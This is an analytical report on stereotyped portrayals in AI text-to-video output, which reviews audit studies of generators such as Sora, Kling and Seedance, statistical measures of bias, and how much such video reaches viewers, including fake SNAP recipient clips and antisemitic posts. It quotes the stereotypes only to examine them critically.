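# Assessing real-world harm from stereotyped synthetic media at scale

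## What is a stereotyped portrayal, and what kinds of harm could it do?

Text-to-video generators, such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, turn a written description, called a prompt, into a short video clip. A prompt rarely specifies everything in the clip, so the generator fills in the rest, including the sex, apparent race and age of the people on screen. Critics argue that these details tend to follow social stereotypes, and that enough such clips will strengthen those stereotypes among viewers. Users can also ask for a demeaning clip outright. Much of the evidence relevant to whether either kind of clip does measurable harm, to whom and how much, comes from older research on television, advertising and image search.

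*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) starts from the textbook definition of a stereotype as a fixed and overgeneralized belief about a group of people. Descriptive stereotypes are about what members of the group are like, prescriptive stereotypes about what they should be like, and proscriptive stereotypes about what they should not do. A single image can convey several of these at once. When *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) asked Americans why it might be harmful to associate women with dining tables, one replied that it "puts women in a box that says they must prepare dinner", while another worried about men who are looked down on for cooking. The distinction between descriptive and prescriptive stereotypes matters for arguments about accuracy. Most nurses are women, so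 a descriptive stereotype about nurses has some statistical basis, but workforce data cannot show that nurses should be women.

Stereotypes need not be unflattering. Corvi and colleagues include praise that reduces a group to one trait, such as the "model minority" myth.

A stereotyped portrayal links a social group to a trait, role or status that people commonly attribute to that group. A portrayal can meet this definition regardless of its maker's intention, its accuracy or its effect on anyone. A clip of a woman working as a nurse therefore qualifies, though on its own it is usually unobjectionable. In such cases, critics object to the pattern across many clips.

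### Harm by depiction and harm by distribution

In a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach divided the harms of machine learning into two kinds. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a good, such as a job or a loan, from people because of their group. Representational harm comes from the way a system depicts the group. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman and colleagues (2023) studied software that labels photographs. They point out that such software seldom hands out opportunities, but it can change how people understand a group, and so the group's standing in society. Much the same is true of video generators. Stereotyping is only one form of representational harm. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) also lists denigration, under-representation and the failure to recognise a group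 at all, and credits the list to the 2017 paper.

Representational harm can occur without allocative harm. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, imagine an applicant whom an algorithm wrongly labels a credit risk but who gets the loan anyway. The applicant loses no money but may think less of themselves. Representational harm can also lead to allocative harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a guide to testing language models, describes it as often "upstream" of allocative harm, as when a manager who has come to think of leaders as men passes over a woman for promotion. The mechanism is plausible, but the guide classifies harms and does not measure how often this happens.

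### Default output and requested content

Default output means the people a generator shows when the prompt does not say who they should be. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRT2V*, tested this in the video generator Open-Sora by making 100 clips each of doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers, using prompts of the form "A doctor is working". The doctors and CEOs were mostly male, and the nurses and teachers mostly female, but when the prompt named a sex, the clips followed it. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) also used prompts that did not say who the person should be, with 30 clips per occupation of a face on a grey background.

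Requested content is a stereotyped or demeaning portrayal that the user asked for. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four video tools for *Innovative AI video generators produce antisemitic, hateful and violent outputs*. All four generated the requested video of a visibly Jewish man operating a "weather control" machine, an allusion to the conspiracy theory that Jews control the weather.

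Some prompts request only part of a stereotyped portrayal. Someone who types "a thief running out of a shop" has asked for a thief but hasn't specified a race, so if the thieves nearly always come out Black, their race is default output.

Requested clips also differ in whether they pass for real footage. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business — and a political tool* (2025) describes one that shows distraught Walmart employees of colour being loaded into an immigration agency's van. A viewer who thinks the footage is real now believes something false. Other clips are plainly fake, with talking animals standing in for Black people. Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* argues that these need not look real to entrench racist beliefs, since American cartoons carried anti-Black propaganda for generations. The cartoons are evidence that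 propagandists thought unrealistic images were useful, but not of how far those images changed anyone's mind, as opposed to pleasing people who already agreed.

### From the clip to the people in it

The usual argument that stereotyped synthetic media cause harm describes a causal chain. A generator produces a skewed set of clips (output), and people watch them (exposure). Viewers then adjust their estimate of how common something is, such as the share of pilots who are men (belief). That estimate affects how they feel about a group, for instance whether they would trust a woman to fly the plane (attitude). Those feelings then affect whom they hire, vote for, help or insult (behaviour). Psychologists have long distinguished between belief, attitude and behaviour. In an example from Wang and colleagues, people who believe that women are warm but less competent tend to feel protective towards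 them, and then promote them less often.

Any step in this sequence can fail. A clip may have no audience. A viewer may notice the skew and discount it, or may know enough pilots to ignore it. Chien and Danks criticize much of the literature for treating exposure to a negative association as if it led straight to acceptance, leaving out critical reasoning and personal experience. The order of the steps can also vary. A frightening clip could make a viewer feel worse about a group without changing their estimate of how common anything is.

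Stereotyped portrayals can also harm the people they depict directly, without changing anyone else's opinion. A Black viewer who sees a clip portraying Black people as monkeys may immediately feel insulted. A less obvious harm is a narrowing of the futures that people can imagine for themselves, which *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) calls "aspirational harm". For example, a girl who only ever sees male engineers may not imagine becoming one.

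Wang and colleagues offer the best pair of terms for sorting these possibilities. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the group depicted. Experiential harm is the distress or insult that a person reports on seeing the portrayal. Their own experiments, on errors in image search, found clear signs of experiential harm and little pragmatic harm. Members of the depicted group can also undergo the changes that count as pragmatic harm. The girl who gives up on engineering is an example if her beliefs about women and engineering have shifted.

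Not everyone would count distress as harm. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) use the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to an interest, meaning something in which a person has a stake. Feinberg classed many unpleasant experiences as "hurts" and "offenses", which become harms only when they impede an interest. By that standard, a moment of disgust at a clip is a hurt, while distress that drives someone off a platform they need for work is a harm. Feinberg also distinguished harms from wrongs, meaning unjust treatment, and held that either can occur without the other. A person could therefore maintain that a demeaning clip wrongs the people it mocks even if every study found no harmful effects, and evidence about media effects cannot settle that claim.

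### Does "harm" name the output or its effect?

Researchers also disagree about whether "representational harm" refers to an output or to its effects. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* defines it as occurring when someone "is represented or referred to" in a negative, stereotypical or denigrating way. On this reading, the harm is complete once the output exists, so counting stereotyped outputs measures harm. Katzman and colleagues explain the term through effects on beliefs and attitudes, but the types they list, including stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, are things a system does, as Corvi and colleagues observe.

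Corvi and colleagues try to clear this up with speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in 1962. Austin distinguished between the words of an utterance, the act a speaker performs in uttering them (the illocutionary act), and the consequences (the perlocutionary effect). For example, a speaker who says "Can you pass the salt?" is making a request, and as a result someone may pass the salt. Under this distinction, stereotyping by a generative system is an act, a type of system behaviour, and representational harm is among its effects in the world.

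Corvi and colleagues' framework adds real clarity, but it has limits. The main effect it describes is the "entrenchment" of harmful social hierarchies, which they hold occurs at the moment of generation because each output reproduces the hierarchy. Changes in people's beliefs and feelings may come then or later. It seems to follow that a clip nobody ever watched has already done harm, in which case no experiment on viewers could count against the claim. The framework also covers only language and judges single outputs, whereas skewed default output is a property of a whole set. For example, a hundred clips in a row of male pilots might imply something about women that one clip would not. Corvi and colleagues expect the framework to extend to such cases with some adaptation.

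Chien and Danks define the harm as a change in people's mental states, such as considering a narrower set of options, feeling more stress, or having a greater fear of confirming a stereotype. Nearly all the definitions they surveyed were based on observable behaviour, such as discrimination or derogatory language, which they regard as evidence of the harm rather than the harm itself. Psychologists already have validated questionnaires for many of these mental states. But Chien and Danks concede that a company can hardly survey its users after every interaction, so in practice it would often have to infer the mental change from behaviour.

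The choice of definition affects what researchers measure. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics evaluations that separates system attributes, hazards and harms, found 104 measures related to representational harm, most of them mathematical or statistical. A higher proportion of the measures for allocative harm drew on people's behaviour or self-reports. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari describe the link between generated content and the distribution of harms and benefits as unclear, and argue that evaluators must define the harm before they pick a metric. Researchers can use "stereotyped portrayal" for the clip, which is at most a hazard, and "pragmatic" and "experiential" harm for its effects on people. A high count of stereotyped clips is then a finding only about the generator until someone studies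 the effects on an audience.

### Reading the numbers

Studies of audiences mostly report their results as one of two effect sizes. The first, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within the groups vary. Suppose one group watches stereotyped clips, another watches neutral ones, and the first group averages 0.20 standard deviations higher on a prejudice scale. Then d = 0.20, which psychologists conventionally call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the stereotyped clips will score higher than a randomly chosen viewer of the neutral ones about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At d = 0.80, conventionally called large, the figure is about 71%.

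The correlation r measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* uses both d and r. Clips of European Americans were more strongly associated with pleasantness than clips of African Americans, with d above 0.8. The gender skew of an occupation in the clips correlated with the real percentage of men in that occupation at r = 0.93. Both values are large, but they describe the generator and don't measure an effect on viewers.

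For two groups of equal size, r converts to d by the formula d = 2r / √(1 − r²), so an r of 0.10 is a d of about 0.20. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, here 0.01, or 1%. That is almost no help in predicting what one viewer will think, but the effect may not be trivial across a large population.

An effect can weaken quickly along a causal chain. In an invented example, exposure correlates with belief at 0.3, belief with attitude at 0.3 and attitude with behaviour at 0.3. If each step depends only on the one before it and the relations are linear, exposure correlates with behaviour at 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027.

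A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with a result. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, calculated with a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Futurism reports that the magazine WIRED gave Sora the prompt "a pilot" ten times and got no women. The 95% interval for the true share of women runs from 0 to about 31%, so ten clips cannot rule out that Sora shows a woman a quarter of the time. If a hundred clips had shown no women, the upper end would be below 4%. Similarly, when a study finds "no effect" but its interval is wide, the true effect could still be substantial.

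Preregistration and registered replication reports give readers more reason to trust a published effect. In preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses and analyses before they collect the data, which stops them from trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. Wang and colleagues preregistered most of their studies and labelled another exploratory. In a registered replication report, several laboratories repeat an earlier study using a method that reviewers have approved in advance, and the journal publishes the result whatever it is. This guards against publication bias, the tendency for positive findings to be published more often than null ones.

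The implicit association test (IAT) is common in research on prejudice. Participants use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as possible. In one round, Black faces share a key with pleasant words and white faces with unpleasant ones; in another, the pairing switches. Someone who is consistently faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words gets a score that indicates an automatic preference for white people. Because the test is indirect, it can detect associations that people would deny or do not notice in themselves. But it measures speed, and a person can react quickly to a familiar stereotype and still reject it. A shift in IAT scores after a video therefore does not show that viewers have changed their beliefs or how they treat anyone.

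## How stereotyped is the output of video generators?

Researchers audit video generators to measure how stereotyped their output is. They write prompts that leave some feature of the person unspecified, generate several clips from each prompt, label the people who appear, and compare the resulting mix of groups with a reference distribution, the mix they count as unbiased. The choices they make at each step can change the result.

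The ten clips of pilots, none of them women, came from an early and widely quoted audit, WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025). Reporters ran 25 prompts, such as "A person walking" and "A disabled person", ten times each in Sora and labelled perceived gender, skin colour and age in the 250 clips. All ten flight attendants were women, as were the nurses, receptionists and childcare workers. The CEOs, college professors, political leaders and religious leaders were men. In the clips about jobs, half the women were smiling and none of the men were. All ten disabled people were in wheelchairs, and none were moving. Skin tone varied more, and half of the political leaders had darker skin.

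With so few clips per prompt, audits can disagree. In *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025) also ran each prompt ten times in Sora. The nurses and secretaries in their clips were all women and the CEOs were overwhelmingly men, but they described the doctors as "somewhat balanced". In a later audit of Sora, at least 28 of 30 clips of doctors showed men. Chance, different prompt wording or an update to Sora could each explain the disagreement.

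### The Video Embedding Association Test

Yongxu Sun and colleagues at the University of Washington released that later audit, *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, in January 2026. The Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) is based on the implicit association test, but instead of reaction times it measures how closely clips of Black people, for example, resemble clips of pleasant things.

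The researchers typed prompts into Sora by hand and collected 3,660 five-second clips, in 122 sets of 30. Some sets showed faces of people whose race or sex the prompt named. Others illustrated pleasant ideas, such as "peace" and "friend", or unpleasant ones, such as "filth" and "murder". The researchers took 20 frames from each clip and ran them through CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images get similar embeddings. They then averaged the 20 embeddings to get one per clip.

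Each face clip then got a score:

s = (average similarity to the pleasant clips) − (average similarity to the unpleasant clips)

The effect size d is then the gap between two groups' average scores, in standard deviations.

To test for significance, the researchers compared the observed gap with the gaps they got by dividing the same clips between the two groups in other ways.

In the calibration comparisons, flowers scored higher on pleasantness than insects (d = 1.54), and musical instruments scored higher than weapons (d = 1.18). European Americans scored higher than African Americans (d = 1.13), and women scored higher than men (d = 1.07). The racial gap was almost entirely between white men and Black men (d = 1.41). Between white women and Black women, it was 0.24 and not significant. Black women also scored well above white men.

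It is hard to say how much of this comes from Sora, because CLIP has biases of its own. Nadeem and colleagues note that earlier work found gender and skin-tone bias in it. If CLIP places images of Black men nearer to images of crime regardless of their expression, VEAT will show a gap even when Sora's clips of Black and white men are equally friendly. Sun and colleagues found that their method agreed closely with human ratings of ten categories such as lakes and garbage dumps (r = 0.91). Human raters also viewed the clips of people, but they recorded apparent race and sex, not pleasantness. Running real footage of Black and white men with matched expressions through CLIP would help to separate the two sources of bias. The gap between women and men may simply reflect smiling, which WIRED found much more often in Sora's women than in its men.

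### Copying reality or exaggerating it

A second version of the test measures whether one set of clips, such as clips of engineers, is closer to clips of men or women, or of white or Black people. Sun and colleagues applied it to 17 occupations and 7 awards (the six Nobel prizes and the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science). The correlation of 0.93 between an occupation's gender score and its real share of men comes from this test. The race scores correlated with the real share of white workers at r = 0.83. For the awards, the correlations were 0.88 with the share of laureates who were men and 0.99 with the share who were not Black. Adding anti-bias instructions to the prompts had mixed results. Sun and colleagues conclude that bias in video generators largely reflects historical patterns.

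The correlation of r = 0.93 shows that jobs with more men get more male-looking clips from Sora, but not how many more, so it can't establish that Sora copies the labour market. On the researchers' workforce figures for the 17 occupations, a generator that showed only men in every majority-male job and only women in the rest would correlate with the real shares at about 0.92. A perfect copy would score 1, so 0.93 fits a slightly noisy copy and a gross exaggeration about equally well. The award figures are weaker evidence still, because four of the seven prizes have never gone to a Black laureate, so the 0.99 depends largely on the Peace Prize, with 12 Black laureates out of 111.

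For each of three occupations (doctors, engineers and software developers), human raters judged more than 27 of Sora's 30 clips to show men. If the number was 28, that is 93%, with a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 99%. Men make up 63% of American doctors, so Sora clearly exaggerated their share. They make up about 86% of engineers, which falls within the interval, so 30 clips are too few to tell whether Sora exaggerated their share or matched it.

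VEAT can also miss a large skew. Its gender score for the doctors was close to zero (d = −0.04), despite the lopsided head count. The researchers think the doctors' clothing affected the similarity scores and masked the signal from their faces. When they compared the clips with clips of male and female doctors instead of men and women in general, the effect size rose above 0.8. If clothing can hide a skew that large, the scores for other jobs are probably rough too.

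### The choice of reference distribution

Many audits use equal shares as their standard instead of the American workforce, so they expect half the people shown in every job to be women. The table applies both standards to clips from Sora. It uses the 2024 US workforce figures from Sun and colleagues, with postsecondary teachers standing in for college professors. The last two columns are in percentage points.

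| Job | Women in the clips | Women in the US workforce | Against equal shares | Against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (WIRED) | 0% | 5% | 50 too few | 5 too few |
| College professor (WIRED) | 0% | 48% | 50 too few | 48 too few |
| Nurse (WIRED) | 100% | 87% | 50 too many | 13 too many |
| Doctor (Sun and colleagues) | 7% at most | 37% | at least 43 too few | at least 30 too few |

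Under equal shares, pilots and professors are equally bad. Under workforce statistics, the pilots are nearly accurate and the professors are badly wrong.

A generator's score also changes when researchers still treat jobs equally but change the target. *Mem2Fair* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a parity score on which 1 means an exact match with the target. The same open video generator, Wan2.2, scored 0.336 when the target was half men and half women, and 0.193 when it was a quarter men and three quarters women.

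The right standard depends on the harm. Workforce statistics are the natural baseline if the worry is that viewers will form false beliefs about who does a job. By that standard, ten male pilots in a row will mislead almost nobody, because most pilots are men. Equal shares of men and women make more sense if the worry is that a girl never sees a woman flying a plane, since clips that match the workforce could still cause that harm. Equal shares are also the only option for prompts such as "a person baking cookies", because there is no census of who does that.

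Workforce statistics are also an uncertain baseline. Sun and colleagues put women at 37.2% of American lawyers, while a survey discussed below uses 41.2%. Both figures are American, but people use these generators worldwide. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, describes its reference figures as "practical proxies rather than universal fairness targets". Equal shares can be far from the real population when there are many groups. With seven ethnic groups, each has a target of about 14%, so a generator that matched the US population, which is about 62% white, would show white people at about four times their target share.

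### How preference tuning changes the skew

Part of the skew comes from a generator's training footage, but later training can add to it. Developers often collect people's choices between pairs of images, train a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the generator to score well on that model. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the gender and ethnicity of the people in generated videos. They wrote prompts about 42 activities, such as baking, driving and praying, with "a person" or, for example, "an East Asian person" as the actor, and ran each prompt ten times. Three AI models labelled the actor's apparent gender and ethnicity in 16 frames per clip.

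One study compared two research generators with preference-tuned versions of the same generators. When the prompt named an ethnicity but not a gender, the share of men rose from about 74% to 76% in one pair and from 88% to 92% in the other. These increases are modest, but the skew was already large. The tuned versions also kept a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame, which is normally a mark of quality but also makes a stereotyped portrayal easier to recognise.

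The findings on ethnicity are less clear. Cai and colleagues report that when the prompt said only "a person", tuning made white people more dominant in the first pair and less dominant in the second. The second change seems to be an artefact of the scoring. The published scores give each group's share minus an equal share, and they add up only if the equal share is a fifth before tuning and a quarter afterwards, apparently because groups that never appeared were left out of the calculation. On that reading, the white share was about 89% both before and after tuning. However, recognisably Black people, already under 1% of the clips, disappeared altogether after tuning.

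The preference data help explain these shifts. In one widely used dataset, annotators preferred images of men for 18 of 26 activities, while in another they preferred images of women for 11 of 18. When researchers tuned a single generator with different reward models, the gender balance shifted towards the gender that each reward model favoured. Tuning therefore passes on the raters' preferences, which favoured white people in both datasets, and does not always make output more male. The generators in the before-and-after comparison date from 2023 and 2024, so current commercial products may behave differently.

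### Stereotypes in stories

Counting faces misses much of what a video can convey, such as who does what. Park, Min and colleagues studied this in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (August 2026), using prompts that describe two people without saying which of them has some trait or suffers some outcome. In one prompt, someone asks a truck driver and an optometrist for help, and one of the two turns out to be useless. The researchers had image generators turn 140 such prompts, half in English and half in Korean, into a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. They then labelled each result as biased, counter-biased or neutral, depending on which person appeared in the unflattering or flattering role.

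Across four commercial models, 25.9% of the photos were biased. The figure was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Korean prompts produced more biased results than English ones, by 7.2 points on average. Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats reveal stereotypes that a single photo does not.

In their results, about 62% of the photos were neutral, compared with about 18% of the comics. A photo can show two people standing side by side, but a comic has to show who fails. Among the non-neutral results, roughly 69% of the photos followed the stereotype, against 54% of the comics. Because fewer comics were neutral, they still had more stereotyped outcomes in total, as well as far more counter-stereotypic ones. Neutral results can also come from a model's failure to follow the prompt, which was the main reason two open models were neutral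 94% of the time.

The researchers also made 24 videos with Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1. In line with the stereotypes, the videos often showed younger people as the creative ones and truck drivers as the incompetent ones. But in a scenario about depending on others, the person who needed help was often the nurse, not the blind person. In one clip, Veo 3.1 added canned laughter after the truck driver failed, which a tally of race and gender would not have caught. Twenty-four clips are too few to estimate how often such things happen.

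### Labels and prompts

People in synthetic clips have no real identity, so every label records how they appear to a person or to software. This matters less for studying harm, because viewers respond to appearances too. The bigger concern is that labellers may not see what the audience would see. Gender labels are fairly reliable, but ethnicity labels are less so. When Cai and colleagues had three people check 400 clips, the AI labels correlated with theirs at 0.89 for gender but only 0.73 for ethnicity. WIRED sorted skin tones with the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatologist's tool that lacks yellow and red hues. *CultureScore* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully video generators depict different cultures, warns that its AI judges may have cultural biases of their own.

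Auditors can't label some of the people in generated videos. The surgeons in WIRED's clips all wore masks, and many of the clips of runners showed only their legs. If auditors drop such clips, their percentages cover only people with visible faces.

The prompts are artificial as well. Few users would ask for a face on a grey background, as VEAT's prompts did. Sun and colleagues also tested richer prompts, such as a librarian sliding a book back onto a shelf. The skews were in the same direction, but the test had only five clips for each of six roles. Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the added detail matters little. Wan2.2's parity score changed only slightly, from 0.336 to 0.319, when they added actions and settings to prompts for 50 occupations.

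Small changes in wording can still matter. Sun and colleagues found that adding the word "working" produced more male-looking clips, and Zhong and colleagues used that word in their audit of Open-Sora. Some products also rewrite a prompt before the generator receives it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) investigates whether this hidden step inserts stereotyped cultural details. An audit of the model alone may therefore not reflect what the product's users see.

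### The generators in use in late 2026

Much of this evidence concerns Sora, which OpenAI has discontinued. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on April 26, 2026, and API access was set to end on September 24. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company intends to bring it back. The Sora audits remain useful as a record of what a popular generator produced, but they provide little evidence of what people are making now.

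Kapwing's *AI Diversity Report* covers more products (Veo 3, Sora 2, Kling and Hailuo Minimax), using data from October 2025. Kapwing sells video-editing software that gives customers access to outside AI models, so this is a vendor's survey. Its staff asked for up to 25 people in one clip ("25 CEOs") and counted them by eye. Men made up 89% of the CEOs. Women's share was 8.67 percentage points below the real figure in high-paying jobs and 7.01 points below it in low-paying ones, so the generators seem to underrepresent women generally rather than mainly in prestigious jobs. The racial mix did differ by pay, as white people made up 77% of those in high-paying jobs and 54% in low-paying ones. These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. The report gives no margins of error, and people in the same clip are not independent observations, since a generator that draws one male CEO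 may well draw 24 more like him.

The most recent figures come from Chen and colleagues, who tested Wan2.2 and two commercial generators, Seedance 2.0 and Kling v2.6, in November 2026. They made eight clips for each of 50 occupations and used software to label gender. When the target is equal shares of men and women, their parity score works out as 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of men. Seedance scored 0.586, which means about 71% of the people were of one gender. Wan2.2 scored 0.336 (83%) and Kling scored 0.122 (94%).

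A second score, the average imbalance within each job, shows that these skews differ in kind. Kling scores 0.439 both within jobs and across all jobs pooled together. That can only happen if practically every job leans towards the same gender, so Kling seems to show one gender almost regardless of the job. Seedance's imbalance is larger within jobs (0.299) than overall (0.207), by more than chance would produce with eight clips per job. Some of its jobs must therefore lean male and others female, as one would expect from occupational stereotypes. Kling would rank as the worse of the two on a single parity score, although its fault is closer to erasure than to stereotyping.

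Other tests cover only part of the field. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven video generators and found that the open ones were less fair than image generators. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) found that none of the videos from leading platforms showed the dances its reporters had requested, a cultural inaccuracy that counting faces would not detect. *VABench* (2025) found that Veo 3 strongly favoured white faces by default, while Seedance, from the Chinese company ByteDance, tended to produce people who looked Asian.

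## How much stereotyped synthetic video do people see?

Audits show what generators produce, but a clip can only change the views of people who watch it. Some published statistics on AI video count the clips people make, while others count the clips people post or the clips platforms show to viewers. Almost none separate stereotyped clips from the rest.

### Clips made

Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues estimate in *Measured from the feed* (2026) that text-to-video services will produce 6.2 to 9.5 billion clips in 2026. They crawled Sora's public feed for 54 days shortly before it closed, tracked a public counter on the video service HeyGen's website, and added figures that six other companies had published.

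More than half of the lower estimate comes from one product, xAI's Grok Imagine. xAI reported 1.245 billion clips in 30 days in early 2026. Grok Imagine makes about four versions for each prompt, so the estimate counts only a quarter of its clips, or 3.8 billion a year. Counting all of them would raise the lower estimate above 17 billion. The occupation audits described above did not include Grok Imagine. Sora, the product they studied most, was producing public clips at a rate of only 22 million a year by the time of the crawl, though its private output is unknown.

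AI clips are also very short, averaging about 6.5 seconds. YouTube says its users upload over 20 million videos a day, or about 7.3 billion a year, which is close to the researchers' median estimate of 7.16 billion AI clips. But the average YouTube video lasts around ten minutes, so the total running time of the AI clips is about 1% of that of YouTube's uploads. This compares only size, and nobody knows what share of AI clips their makers post on YouTube or anywhere else.

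### Clips posted

TikTok had labelled a total of 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, according to Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. That total is small for TikTok. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) collected about 5 million posts from a single hour in April 2024, more than 99% of that hour's posts. Coignion and colleagues cite an estimate of 269 million posts for a full day that month. At that daily rate, 1.3 billion videos is about five days of posts.

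The label count probably misses a lot of synthetic video. When the publication Indicator tested platforms' labelling in March 2026, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator as AI-made, but TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn did not, according to IPTC, a standards body for news media.

### Clips served and watched

Kapwing's staff opened a new TikTok account in May 2026 and manually classified the first 500 videos it showed them. They judged 294 (59%) to be "AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated content made to collect views. The same test on YouTube Shorts gave 21%. Each figure comes from one account, before the platform had tailored its recommendations to the user. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* describes the method as transparent but subjective.

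The 59% is hard to reconcile with the production figures. Even if people posted all those 7.16 billion clips to TikTok, the clips would make up only about 7% of its posts at the 2024 rate. TikTok may favour AI clips when it fills a new user's feed. Kapwing also used a broader definition that included compilations with AI-written scripts and voiceovers.

The share also varies widely by topic. Among videos featured on TikTok's tag pages, Kapwing counted 57.4% as slop in the children's category, 33.8% in health and 1.3% in fashion. However, a study described by Search Engine Journal identified only 5.3% of roughly 1,000 biomedical education videos on YouTube and TikTok as AI-generated. None of these counts recorded stereotypes, so a high share of synthetic video doesn't mean that people see many stereotyped videos.

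A small fraction of videos gets most of the views. On the Chinese platform Kuaishou, *Shorter Is Different* (2024) found that the top 0.1% of videos got 58.8% of all views, while the bottom 80% got 1.6%. In an older TikTok sample, *#TulsaFlop* (2020) found that the top 1% got 76% of plays. Both studies covered all kinds of video. If AI clips follow the same pattern, the average skew of a generator's output is a poor guide to what people watch, because the few clips that get most of the views are unrepresentative.

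One clip can therefore matter more than thousands of others. A fabricated video of an Indian man making rotis on his bare stomach drew 28 million views, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Viral Video Spreads Harmful Stereotypes About India* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its summaries are AI-generated, so the view count may be inaccurate.

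Samples of popular clips can easily mislead. The research group AI Forensics, in *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), studied 354 TikTok accounts whose 43,000 mostly AI-made posts had 4.5 billion views. That is about 105,000 views per post, compared with a mean of 2,533 for all posts in the April 2024 hour. But AI Forensics looked specifically for accounts that try to game TikTok's algorithm by posting in volume, so the gap doesn't show that AI clips in general get more views. The software used to collect videos can also skew a sample. *WhichTok?* (2026) compared tools for collecting TikTok data and found that Apify returned videos with higher view counts than the others did.

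### The food-benefits videos of November 2025

The best-documented case of stereotyped AI video reaching a mass audience began during the US government shutdown of autumn 2025. The shutdown interrupted payments from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, on November 1. Around that date, people used Sora to make videos of fictional SNAP recipients.

In one video, a woman in Atlanta tells a reporter that she sells $2,000 of food stamps every month for $1,200. In *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP*, Duke (2025) traced it to a TikTok account that posted it on October 28. The account labelled all its content as AI-generated, and the post's description included the same disclosure. In another clip, described by Greene (2026) in *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions*, a woman complains about supporting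 seven children by seven men. The health policy organisation KFF was monitoring social media at the time and found several such videos that gained millions of views within days. Most showed Black women arguing with shop workers, stealing groceries or boasting of living on benefits without a job.

On October 31, Fox News published an online story that treated the women as real, under the headline "SNAP beneficiaries threaten to ransack stores over government shutdown". After critics pointed out that the women were AI-generated, Fox changed the headline to "AI videos of SNAP beneficiaries complaining about cuts go viral". Blavity noted that the page kept its original date. Techdirt complained that Fox had rewritten the story at the same address instead of properly admitting the error, but Wilkins, in *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People*, described a "huge correction". Fox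 may have added a notice after the first rewrite.

The videos gave a false picture of who receives SNAP. *Characteristics of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Households* (Ward and Monkovic, 2026) gives the latest federal figures, which cover the 2024 fiscal year. Non-Hispanic white people made up 35.5% of recipients and African Americans 24.7%. The programme had no race on record for another 16.6%, and leaving those people out raises the shares to about 43% and 30%. News coverage often gave the white share as 37%, a figure that Black Enterprise attributes to the Food Research and Action Center. White people are the largest group of recipients but not a majority, so Axios overstated their share when it said that most recipients are white.

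Children made up 39% of recipients and people aged 60 or over another 20%, so the unemployed mother shown in the videos is far from typical. The clips also claim that recipients sell their benefits, but checking that would require data on fraud, which these figures don't include.

It is also unclear how the videos affected opinion. Axios reported that they seemed to turn some commenters against SNAP, and that one user recognised a video as fake but urged others to share it anyway because it supported their view of SNAP fraud. That user already held the view, and nobody recorded what the other commenters had thought beforehand. Nor has anyone published the videos' total view count or the number of people who saw them only through Fox.

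### Antisemitic clips

CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) analyses 307 posts from five platforms between January 2025 and February 2026. CyberWell, a non-profit that reports antisemitic content to platforms, found the posts with keyword searches and AI detection tools. Its analysts checked each post against a widely used definition of antisemitism, plus two categories that CyberWell added. The posts are mostly in English and include songs and images as well as video.

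Together the posts had 30.3 million views, barely more than the roti clip alone. A quarter of the posts were on Instagram, and they got 62% of the views. One Instagram user, who makes fake news segments, accounted for 5.5% of the posts and 18.6% of the views. About a third of the posts portrayed Jews as greedy or obsessed with money, often in cartoonish scenes of people chasing coins. A third called for, justified or glorified violence against Jews, which can cause harm that has little to do with stereotypes.

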